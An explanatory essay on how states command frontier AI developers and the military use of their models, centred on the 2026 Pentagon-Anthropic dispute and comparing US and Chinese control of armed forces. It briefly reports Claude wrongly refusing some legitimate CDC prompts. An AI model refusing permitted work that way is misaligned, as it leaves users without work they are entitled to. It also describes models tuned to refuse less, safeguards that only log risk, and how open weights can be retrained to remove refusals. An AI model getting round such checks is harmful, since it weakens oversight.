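# State command over frontier AI developers and the military use of their models

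## What it means for a state to command an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Their models write software, summarise documents and analyse data for almost any customer, and armed forces have become important customers. How far can a state bring such a company, and the military uses of its models, under political direction? Political direction means decisions by a government, legislature or ruling party about what an organisation must or must not do. Command, its strictest form, is the authority to give binding orders, as distinct from buying a service or setting general rules.

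The American military took up these models quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Troops now use AI for planning, logistics and targeting, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, and more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's main AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months of its launch. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, because it had refused to drop two contractual limits on the use of its model, Claude, and the Pentagon had excluded it from defence work as a "supply-chain risk".

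Several American institutions take part in such decisions. The White House sets policy, and the president commands the armed forces. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025) buys the models and negotiates the terms. The Commerce Department controls exports and runs a centre that tests new models by agreement with their developers. Congress writes the laws and approves spending, and the courts decide whether the executive has acted lawfully. Developers train the models, while cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle own many of the computers that run them. In China, the Communist Party has authority over both the government and the army. The Central Military Commission (CMC), a party and state body, commands the armed forces, and the ministries and regulators deal with the firms. The Cairo Review's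 *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists model registration, data rules, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power among the civilian tools.

### The disagreement over who decides

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, asks who should decide how armed forces use powerful AI: governments, or the firms that build it.

The case for state command starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, and a legislature can cut off the money, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Pentagon officials therefore hold that operational decisions belong to elected leaders and military commanders, and they worry that company limits would reduce their flexibility in fast-moving situations, according to eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications*. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and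 other 5 tech companies* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators Anthropic's position was like Boeing supplying aircraft and then telling the military whom it could shoot at. Some critics of the Pentagon share part of the concern. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to private corporations making decisions in warfare that are properly the obligations of states.

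Ordinarily, the military decides what it wants to buy, and companies decide what they will sell and on what conditions. Tech Policy Press describes the Anthropic dispute as a procurement disagreement of this kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He still refused, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address.

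These two reasons do not have equal standing. A claim about reliability rests on the maker's knowledge of its own product. The Boeing comparison supports the supplier here, because an aircraft manufacturer that states the speed at which a wing will fail is not deciding what the military attacks. A claim that the law is out of date is a political judgement, and an elected government can fairly answer that updating the law is the legislature's job.

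Legislatures have done little of that job. Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that companies have been using their own rules to fill a gap in the law, and that contracts are a poor substitute for governance. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, for example, is internal policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. So when the Pentagon asks for a contract that permits "any lawful use" of a model, that term restrains it only as much as the law does. Senator Elizabeth Warren notes in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war (Warren, 2026).

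### Regulator, customer, owner, commander

A state can have four different relationships with a company, and much of the confusion in the public debate comes from conflating them.

As a regulator, the state sets rules for a whole class of firms and leaves each to run its business within them. In 2023, for instance, President Biden required developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government.

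As a customer, a state agrees terms with a supplier and can walk away if it dislikes them. This gives a rich customer real power, but that power has legal limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, separates contractual power from sovereign power. Ending a contract or declining to award one is an exercise of contractual power, and the court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI supplier it likes. In the court's view, the government exercised sovereign power when it barred a company from every federal agency and told all defence contractors to stop trading with it, and it lacked the legal basis this required. The limits are still in dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that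 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a different statute on 25 September 2026, and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

A state that owns enough shares in a developer can appoint its directors and replace its management. The US government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel. But ownership is an imprecise means of control. The Cairo Review argues that what matters is who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decision, and a state can acquire much of this power without buying shares, a process often called soft nationalisation.

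A commander gives orders that the recipient has a duty to obey. A colonel who dislikes a lawful order cannot negotiate its terms or take the regiment elsewhere. American officials do not normally have this authority over an AI developer, but the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to make the company supply Claude without its limits.

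One government can hold several of these positions at once, which gives it much of its leverage. A company that refuses the government's terms as a customer may soon need its permission as a regulator.

### How a model reaches a soldier

The points at which a company can refuse are easier to see by following a model from the developer to the military user.

A developer first trains the model, which produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run it. In training, the developer also shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses, and developers adjust this for government work. Anthropic advertises that its Claude Gov models, built for national security agencies, refuse less when they handle classified material. The Pentagon has also wanted models that refuse less. A contract document that The Intercept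 obtained describes OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The document is therefore decent evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but weak evidence that it got them.

Such refusals are a crude way to enforce a policy because the model responds to the text of a request and has little information about who is asking or why. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The obstruction was unintentional, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

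A second layer consists of safeguards, software that monitors a model in use. On the commercial version of Claude, this software can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The California court found that on Claude Gov it cannot intervene and only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot read.

A developer also sets a usage policy, which governs what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy a purely contractual limit. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the military uses the model.

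A supplier can therefore put refusals in its contract without putting them in its model, or vice versa. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, with its standard guardrails. Google and xAI agreed to the clause and also removed some of the restrictions in their models. Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI, supplying a model that refused less under a contract that prohibited more uses.

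The model next needs somewhere to run. The Pentagon grades its networks by "Impact Level". Level 6 is the standard for classified data in the cloud, and level 7 is stricter, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Developers seldom have such facilities of their own. Claude reached classified users through the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure platforms and cloud services, Fortune (2026) reports. Either company could have declined to host Claude, and security officials can withhold clearance. Clearance used to take 18 months or more; newer suppliers told Reuters that it now takes less than three months. Even on a classified network, a model may not be connected to any weapon. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat on top of existing software and had no connection to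 anything that could carry out a weapon command.

The last issue is updates. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, the company must train a new model and hand it over, and the cloud companies and the Pentagon test each one before approving it. The developer can decline to supply the new model, and the Pentagon can decline to install it. Judges have disagreed about how much influence this leaves the company. The California court stressed that Anthropic has no access after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the Washington appeals court's ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Both descriptions are consistent with the company having almost no control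 over the copy in use and strong control over the next one.

TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that users can inspect and modify open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. A military that has the weights and the skill to retrain them can remove refusals it dislikes, which leaves the original developer with little to withhold.

### Five questions for any arrangement

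Social scientists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent may have aims of its own. Controllability is how reliably the agent does what its political principal wants, even when it disagrees. Five questions help assess how controllable an agent is under a given arrangement, whether it is an army or a company.

1. **Who may give an order?** An officer can order a soldier to use a model. The engineer who helps the soldier with it answers to an employer and a contract, even at close quarters: under an amendment described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), OpenAI's staff can work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations.

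2. **Who can see whether the agent followed it?** Here both sides are partly blind. The Pentagon can test a model's answers but cannot read off from the weights everything the model might do. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Congress may see less than either. Warren had to ask the Pentagon for the text of its agreements with the eight companies.

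3. **Who can punish?** A customer can stop paying. A government can also shut a firm out of a market, and Anthropic feared that the full set of measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Whether such a penalty lasts depends on the courts.

4. **Who can replace the agent?** By September 2026 about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work on Claude had moved to other suppliers, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters. In the same remarks, which Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports, he called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. A buyer with several good suppliers has less need to command any of them.

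5. **Can the agent leave?** Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. President Trump ordered a phase-out of six months and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful while it lasted, so even this departure was not entirely on the company's own terms. A developer that does leave takes its staff and its future models with it, but it has no switch to turn off the copy already installed.

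## How constitutional governments command their armed forces

An army strong enough to defeat an enemy is also strong enough to seize power at home. Peter Feaver's *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996) defines the problem as reconciling a military that can do whatever civilians ask with one that does only what they authorise. Constitutional governments deal with it largely through law, under which elected civilians give the orders, a legislature controls the money and courts punish disobedience. The United States, which has never had a military coup, shows how these controls work together.

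### From the president to a unit

The US Constitution splits authority over the armed forces between the president, who is commander in chief, and Congress, which has the power to declare war, raise armies and write the rules that govern them. Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time, so every new Congress has to vote on the money.

If the president orders an air strike in the Middle East, the order goes to the defence secretary, a civilian, and then to the head of Central Command, the four-star officer who runs American operations in that region. This commander passes it to a subordinate, such as the officer in charge of the region's naval forces, who gives it to a ship or squadron. The U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions set this route as far as the regional commander, unless the president directs otherwise. Under the same provisions, the chairman of the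 Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, may transmit orders but has no authority to command. The heads of the army, navy and air force are also outside the chain of command; they recruit, train and equip forces for the regional commanders to use.

Congress set this arrangement in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Before then, it was not always clear whether the regional commander or the separate services ran an operation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for legislators, some observers blamed this confusion for failures in the early 1980s, including the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran. The Act put the forces in each operation under one commander, who is responsible to the secretary and the president. It also gave that commander powers to enforce orders, including a say in choosing subordinate commanders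 and the authority to suspend officers and convene courts-martial.

Congress has some control over who holds the top defense posts. The Senate must confirm combatant commanders, service secretaries and service chiefs, so an officer who wants a top post needs the support of senators as well as the president. The president can still remove a combatant commander, but since December 2025 the U.S. Code's *Commanders of combatant commands* section has required the president to give Congress the reason within five days.

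Congress also controls the armed forces through funding. It has sometimes restricted the use of funds to reduce troops or equipment in a region below a set level, which limits the president's choices without giving anyone an order. However, the Congressional Research Service found no public way for Congress to directly track what each combatant command spends, because the money usually flows through the military services.

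### The duty to obey and the duty to refuse

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, makes disobedience a crime. Article 90 applies to anyone who wilfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. The command must be directed specifically at the subordinate, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. Article 92 covers general orders and regulations, and other lawful orders that a service member has a duty to obey.

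Both articles apply only to lawful orders. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026) explains that under military law, an order to perform a military duty is inferred to be lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at their own peril. If the case reaches a court-martial, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

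The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted in POGO's *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. Obedience is no defence if the person knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley under this rule for his part in the 1968 massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. According to War on the Rocks, the court reasoned that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known it was illegal to slaughter defenceless civilians.

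Troubling orders are usually less clearly unlawful than Calley's. Maurer notes that military law does not exactly define an unlawful order, and that the code does not make failing to refuse one a separate crime. In a doubtful case, then, a soldier who obeys can usually rely on the obedience defence, while one who refuses commits an offence if the order turns out to be lawful. Fidell, Fissell and Cave (2025) warn in *Sourcebook*, a guide to the law on military orders, that disobedience may bring significant penalties and damage a career.

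Armies need this bias towards obedience because they could not fight if they debated every order. But it means the duty to refuse protects most against obvious atrocities and least against new kinds of operation whose legality lawyers dispute. Officers bear more of this duty than the troops below them. Enlisted personnel swear to obey the president and their officers, whereas officers swear an oath to the Constitution that contains no promise to obey the president. Mark Hertling, a retired general whom Maurer quotes, concludes that officers must judge the legality of the orders they receive.

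### Huntington's two kinds of control

Legal penalties only partly explain why generals, who command the weapons, obey politicians. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished two methods of control. Objective control turns officers into professionals who stay out of politics and accept politicians' decisions on foreign and military policy. In return, politicians leave them considerable freedom within their own field. Subjective control draws the military into politics and ties it to the outlook or interests of those in power. Party armies such as China's rely heavily on it. Huntington preferred objective control because he thought subjective control made armies worse at fighting.

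The main objection to Huntington's argument is that it is circular. He counted obedience to civilians as part of what makes an officer professional, so professionalism cannot also explain why the officer obeys. If a general defies a president, the only explanation the theory allows is that he was not professional. *Agency Theory*, a paper on civil-military relations in Africa, suggests that officers obey in exchange for autonomy, which would explain their obedience without circularity. But the historian Richard Kohn objects that the more freedom officers have over military affairs, the less control civilians have over them.

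Huntington's predictions also fared badly. He thought the United States could meet the Soviet threat only by replacing its liberal values with conservative ones, but it expanded civil rights and social welfare and outlasted the Soviet Union. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007) add in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* that friction between American politicians and generals increased after the Cold War, when a smaller foreign threat should have eased it.

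Professional ethics can also make obedience harder. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, notes that the officer's code requires officers to obey lawful orders and refuse unethical ones. These requirements conflict when an order is both lawful and unethical.

### Feaver's model of watching and punishing

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treated civilians as the principal and the military as the agent, and asked when incentives would lead the agent to do as it was told. In his terms, an agent is "working" when it diligently pursues what the principal wants and "shirking" when it pursues something else, however hard it tries. Officers seldom shirk by openly refusing an order. Sulmasy and Yoo note that they can instead delay carrying it out, leak it to the press, or exaggerate the troops it would need and the casualties it would cause.

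Civilians can respond by watching more closely. They can delegate less, promote officers who share their aims, and hold hearings and audits. They can rely on journalists, think tanks and rival services to report problems. Close supervision has a drawback, though, because a president who personally plans the battles loses much of the benefit of having generals. When civilians catch an officer shirking, their options range from a private rebuke to budget cuts, dismissal, retirement at a lower rank or a court-martial.

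In simplified form, the agent obeys when:

*gain from disobeying < chance of detection × chance of punishment × cost of punishment*

The gain is how much better off the officer would be by following their own preference than by obeying. Suppose an officer would gain 10 by disobeying, with a 0.9 chance of detection, a 0.9 chance of punishment once detected, and a punishment that would leave them 50 worse off. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 40.5, far more than 10, so the officer obeys. In the table, one number changes at a time. All the figures are invented.

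| Situation | Gain | Detection | Punishment | Cost | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely supervised officer | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 | 40.5 | Obeys |
| Actions that civilians can rarely see | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 50 | 9 | Disobeys |
| General who is hard to dismiss | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 50 | 9 | Disobeys |
| Officer with far more to gain | 45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 | 40.5 | Disobeys |

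Nobody can measure these quantities in a real dispute, so the formula shows which factors matter but cannot give exact forecasts. Its most useful feature is the separate term for punishment. Earlier principal-agent theories assumed that punishment automatically followed detection, but Feaver recognised that a politician may know exactly what a general is doing and still be too weak to stop it.

The model also assumes that soldiers will accept punishment. Because an army could use its weapons to resist, Feaver doubted that his model would suit countries where the military does not recognise civilians' right to punish it. *Agency Theory* argues for applying the model more widely, because regional organisations can impose penalties when a government cannot. It cites the African Union's action against Mauritania's membership after a coup in 2005. But the coup was not reversed, which supports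 Feaver's caution.

Feaver combined the model with the principle that civilians in a democracy have "the right to be wrong". An officer who quietly sabotages a foolish policy is still shirking, even if the country benefits. This is persuasive for questions of strategy or spending, but much less so for questions of law, because civilians may be entitled to choose a bad policy without being entitled to choose an illegal one. Sulmasy and Yoo apply the model to military lawyers who resisted President George W. Bush's plan to try terrorism suspects before special military commissions. Yoo was not a neutral observer, since he had worked on the administration's detention policy at the Justice Department. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the commissions violated the Geneva Conventions, which partly vindicated the lawyers.

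### Truman and MacArthur

The best-known test of American civilian control came in the Korean War. After Chinese forces intervened in the winter of 1950, President Harry Truman decided to fight for limited aims. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the forces in Korea, publicly challenged the decision and pressed for outright victory. Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

MacArthur was certain to be caught, since he had made his case in public, but it was much less certain that he would be punished. He was a national hero, and he came home to cheering crowds and an invitation to address both houses of Congress. In a speech that July he rejected the idea that soldiers "owe primary allegiance or loyalty to those who temporarily exercise" executive power, and said that they owed it to the country and its Constitution. The officer's oath gives that argument some appeal, but it did not help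 MacArthur, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief and a disagreement over strategy does not make an order unlawful.

The system passed the test because MacArthur gave up his command and fought back with speeches, without calling on his troops. The dismissal also showed later generals that even a very popular officer could lose his post. A study by the political scientist Michael Desch, which Sulmasy and Yoo cite, found no significant problems of civilian control during the rest of the Cold War. The dismissal may have contributed to this, though the shared Soviet threat probably also mattered.

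Forty years later, Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, helped defeat President Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and kept his job. Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare his case with MacArthur's in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*. The chiefs objected to Clinton directly, while the military lobbied Congress and officers leaked threats of mass resignation. Clinton settled for a compromise. In Sulmasy and Yoo's account, civilians could watch the military closely in these years, but Clinton was too weak politically to punish a figure like Powell. This matches the third row of the table.

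Powell's case also shows how officers can benefit from answering to both the president and Congress. When the two disagree, the military can appeal to one against the other, and officers who testify honestly before Congress may look disloyal to the White House. The political scientist Deborah Avant argues that British civilians have firmer control over their military because a parliamentary system joins the executive and the legislature. But the American division gives Congress a chance to hear about a mistake a president would rather hide.

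### Nuclear custody and coded locks

The threat of punishment is a poor safeguard against an act that could destroy a city, so American leaders tried to make it physically difficult to disobey orders about nuclear weapons. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the military planned to use a third bomb on 19 August. When Truman learned of this, he told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval, according to Kos and Gibbons (2025).

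The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which would hand them to the military only if the president directed it to. Officers therefore had no bomb they could drop without permission. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that the military could not even practise with empty bomb casings, because the casings were secret.

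Civilian custody lasted little more than a decade. In 1950 Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores for training. In April 1951, the month he dismissed MacArthur, he authorised the transfer of a few complete weapons to the military for storage on Guam, without first consulting the commission. President Dwight Eisenhower transferred many more, and in 1957 he allowed field commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain situations without his explicit approval. Civilians held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs when he took office in 1953, but the military controlled 90% of about 18,000 by the time he left in 1961.

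Wellerstein found no single decision behind this reversal. The Soviet bomb made speed seem more important, and later commissioners fought less hard to keep custody. Newer weapons also lacked removable cores, so civilians could no longer store the vital part separately. He cautioned against blaming the technology, since engineers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had been the priority.

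Coded locks built into the weapons, called permissive action links, recovered some of this control while leaving the weapons with the military. A unit can guard, maintain and move a locked weapon but cannot arm it until someone higher up releases the code. President John F. Kennedy, worried about the security of American weapons in Europe, stopped sending them to NATO allies until plans for such locks were under way. According to the National Security Archive, a research group, the locks were meant to stop an ally from seizing a weapon and to prevent "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

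The Joint Chiefs objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, but in June 1962 Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units, as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records. The U.S. Department of Defense put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile, until officials had considered a feasibility report, according to its *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

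A lock can stop a unit from firing without permission, even if its officer does not care about punishment, but it cannot make a unit fire. It also does not restrain the leader who gives permission. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* warns that even this does not guarantee civilian control, because presidents may defer to military expertise.

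### When the doubtful order comes from the top

Most of these controls protect civilian leaders from a disobedient military, but they offer much less protection when those leaders give an order that may be illegal. In 2025 the United States carried out at least 35 strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it said were smuggling drugs. Maurer reports that most expert commentators judged the strikes illegal. Yet a drone operator who consulted the official manual would have found little reason to refuse, because the order came down the proper chain of command and concerned a military mission. News outlets also reported an order to kill shipwrecked survivors in connection with the first strike. Maurer argues that such an order would be so plainly unlawful that an officer should disobey it.

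Officers who are unsure can ask a military lawyer, but civilian leaders can weaken that safeguard too. In February 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the army and air force, claiming that they would be "roadblocks". A classified Justice Department memo on the strikes made refusal extremely hard, according to ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?* Troops do seem to know that obedience has limits. In a June 2025 survey of 818 active-duty personnel, described in Kiowa County Press' *Just follow orders or obey the law?*, only 9% said they would "obey any order". But survey answers are weak evidence of what troops would do under pressure from a superior.

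Even reminding troops of the rule has become risky. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and five other Democratic members of Congress released a video urging service members to refuse illegal orders. Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could have lowered his retirement rank and pay. A federal judge blocked the punishment on free-speech grounds in February 2026, two days after prosecutors failed to obtain an indictment against the six, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from downgrading Sen. Mark Kelly's military rank, pay* (2026). The government has appealed. The ruling relied on Kelly's status as a retiree, so it offers less protection to officers still in service.

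Civilian control depends a good deal on habit and trust, as well as on laws and penalties. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, Feaver and Kohn observe that senior officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works, and that civilian leaders seem to think about it even less. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) reviewed three decades of his own work and judged that he had been right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice. He urged future scholars to put more weight on the norms that build trust between soldiers and politicians.

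## How China's ruling party commands its army

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party. The PLA pledges loyalty to the party rather than to a constitution, and most of its officers are party members, as Li (2022) explains in *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army*.

### From the party leader to the theatre commands

The Central Military Commission (CMC) is at the top of the army's chain of command. Formally, it is two commissions with the same members. The party's Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior members, chooses one, and the national legislature elects the other. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chairs both. The legislature votes four to six months after the party does, so a change of leader could briefly leave the two commissions with different chairmen. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* describes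 how Xi dealt with this in 2017 by writing the chairman's authority into the party's charter as well as the state's constitution.

The defence ministry has no place in the chain of command. According to Wirth's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025), orders run from Xi through the CMC's Joint Operations Command Centre to five theatre commands, each controlling most of the land, sea and air forces in its region. Defence ministers used to sit on the CMC, but Dong Jun, minister for almost three years, has never received a seat, according to Head Topics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*.

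Xi built this chain in reforms that began in 2015. Four general departments, for staff, politics, logistics and armaments, had stood between the commission and the troops and had grown strong enough to undermine it. Xi abolished them and gave their work to smaller agencies, which sit inside the commission and cannot issue operational orders. He also separated the command of operations from the raising and training of forces, much as the Goldwater-Nichols Act did in the United States. In China the split also had a political purpose, because officers who held both powers had become "lords of their own estates", in a Chinese phrase that Li quotes, and had ample opportunity for corruption.

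### The chairman decides

The chairman of the CMC makes its decisions, although it is formally a committee. The state constitution has included this "chairman responsibility system" since 1982, but Xi's predecessors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao left much of the work to their deputies. Critics at the time spoke of a "vice-chairman responsibility system", according to Mulvenon's (2022) testimony to a US congressional commission, *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*. General Xu Caihou, whose duties included military discipline, even refused to open investigations that Hu had ordered.

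Xi turned the principle into a set of procedures. Snape has pieced together parts of the commission's unpublished work rules from Chinese articles about them. The chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments and spending on major projects, and must sign every document the commission issues. Vice-chairmen need his permission before leaving Beijing to inspect troops. Lower levels must ask for instructions on important matters and then report how they carried them out, and inspectors check that they did. The system therefore depends as much on accurate reports from below as on orders from above, and it can stall if too many requests arrive.

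Xi is also the only member of the CMC who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the party. No military officer has sat on that committee since 1997. Li argues that this arrangement keeps other party leaders from making allies among the generals. It also means that, at the top, the party controls the army through Xi alone.

### One decision in a brigade

Every major unit from the regiment upwards has two heads of equal grade, a commander and a political commissar. It also has a party committee, whose smaller standing committee makes the important decisions. The following example is invented, but the procedure is the one that Li describes, as does Yuhan Lim (2026), a major in the Singapore Army, in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*

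Suppose a theatre command tells a brigade to send a battalion to a landing exercise next month, and a third of the brigade's vehicles need repair. The brigade's party standing committee, which has five or six members, considers how to carry out the order. The commissar usually serves as its secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. The committee handles operations, personnel and logistics as well as politics, so its members can discuss which battalion should go and which vehicles to repair first. They are nominally equal and decide by vote.

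The commander and the commissar then divide the work. The commander trains the battalion and gets it to the coast. The commissar handles political education, party discipline and morale, and can co-sign the commander's orders. Both are accountable for carrying out the committee's decision.

If a real emergency breaks out during the exercise, the commander may act without calling a committee meeting. Afterwards he must report to the committee on how he used this authority and the results. The definition of an emergency is not very precise, so a cautious commander may prefer to call the meeting.

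### Speed against loyalty

The US Army treats unity of command, meaning one commander with full authority, as a principle of war. By that standard the Chinese system has obvious faults, several of which Yuhan Lim describes. The commander and the commissar, as equals, take longer to decide than one person would, and the rules give no clear way to settle a disagreement between them. Subordinates may hear two versions of an order. Each leader may go along with the other to avoid conflict, and neither feels fully responsible for the result. The commissar also assesses the commander's performance for the commander's superior, which gives the commander a reason to avoid risks.

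Yuhan Lim still defends the basic idea, arguing that most military decisions are not urgent, that a second opinion catches mistakes, and that the emergency rule covers the urgent ones. Commissars also look after welfare and morale, which Western armies mostly leave to senior enlisted soldiers. They can also take over a unit, as in a 1988 clash with Vietnam at Johnson South Reef, when the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced the captain and directed the fighting.

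The party keeps commissars mainly to ensure the army's loyalty. It dropped dual command only once, briefly, in the late 1930s. Disloyalty increased almost at once and Mao Zedong restored the system, according to The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* (2023). One wartime episode is weak evidence that dual command keeps the army loyal, but it helps explain why party leaders consider the system essential.

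The claim that dual command slows the PLA in battle is also largely untested, because the PLA has not fought a modern war. Other features of the system may do more harm. Wirth reports that political study takes up 20 to 40% of working hours, depending on the post. He also finds that Xi's centralisation pushes decisions up the hierarchy, although PLA doctrine calls for mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and lets subordinates choose the method. Chinese military writers had themselves complained that many commanders could not judge a situation, understand their orders, decide in time, deploy their troops or cope with surprises, and removing the commissars would not fix those weaknesses.

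### Supervisors who belong to the army

The Chinese Red Army of the late 1920s included many men from rival armies, and the party sent in commissars from outside to watch them, a practice borrowed from Soviet Russia. Li disputes the still common view that commissars monitor the army for the civilian party.

Today's political officers come from the army's own ranks and wear its uniform. A unit's political staff report to its heads and take guidance from the political department one level up, which is also part of the army. No civilian party office supervises them. Their grades, pay and promotion depend on the PLA, so a commissar who wants a better post gains more from a unit that looks successful than from exposing its failures. Li concludes that commissars tend to cooperate with commanders, report good results and cover up bad ones. He relies on a general finding from the study of bureaucracies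 that inspectors do their job half-heartedly unless a separate career path rewards them for finding fault.

As evidence, Li points out that Xi's anti-corruption campaign caught as many political officers as military, logistics and armament officers. This count is suggestive, but it isn't proof and is weaker than the incentive argument, because it doesn't account for the size of each group and the leadership chose whom to investigate.

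Xi seems to have reached a similar view. He took discipline inspection, criminal investigation and the military courts away from the political departments and gave them their own chains of command leading to the chairman. Investigators no longer depend on the unit they investigate. But they remain part of the military, so the party still has no civilian body that watches the army from outside.

### The purges up to December 2026

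Xi used the discipline system heavily. Between 2012 and 2014 the party expelled more than 80 generals, and in 2014 and 2015 it moved against Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, two recently retired vice-chairmen of the CMC. A second wave began in 2023 and included officers Xi himself had promoted. Five of the six officers who joined him on the commission in 2022 have since been purged. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) and official reports give the dates.

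| Officer | Post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Expelled from the party in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of the Political Work Department | Expelled in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |

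The purge goes well below the commission. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged between 2022 and February 2026. Another 65 had missed meetings where observers expected them, for a total of 101 confirmed or possible cases. Fravel, in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, compares this with about 176 posts in the PLA's leadership. The ratio is 57%, but the share of posts affected is probably lower, because some posts lost more than one holder and some of the missing officers may reappear.

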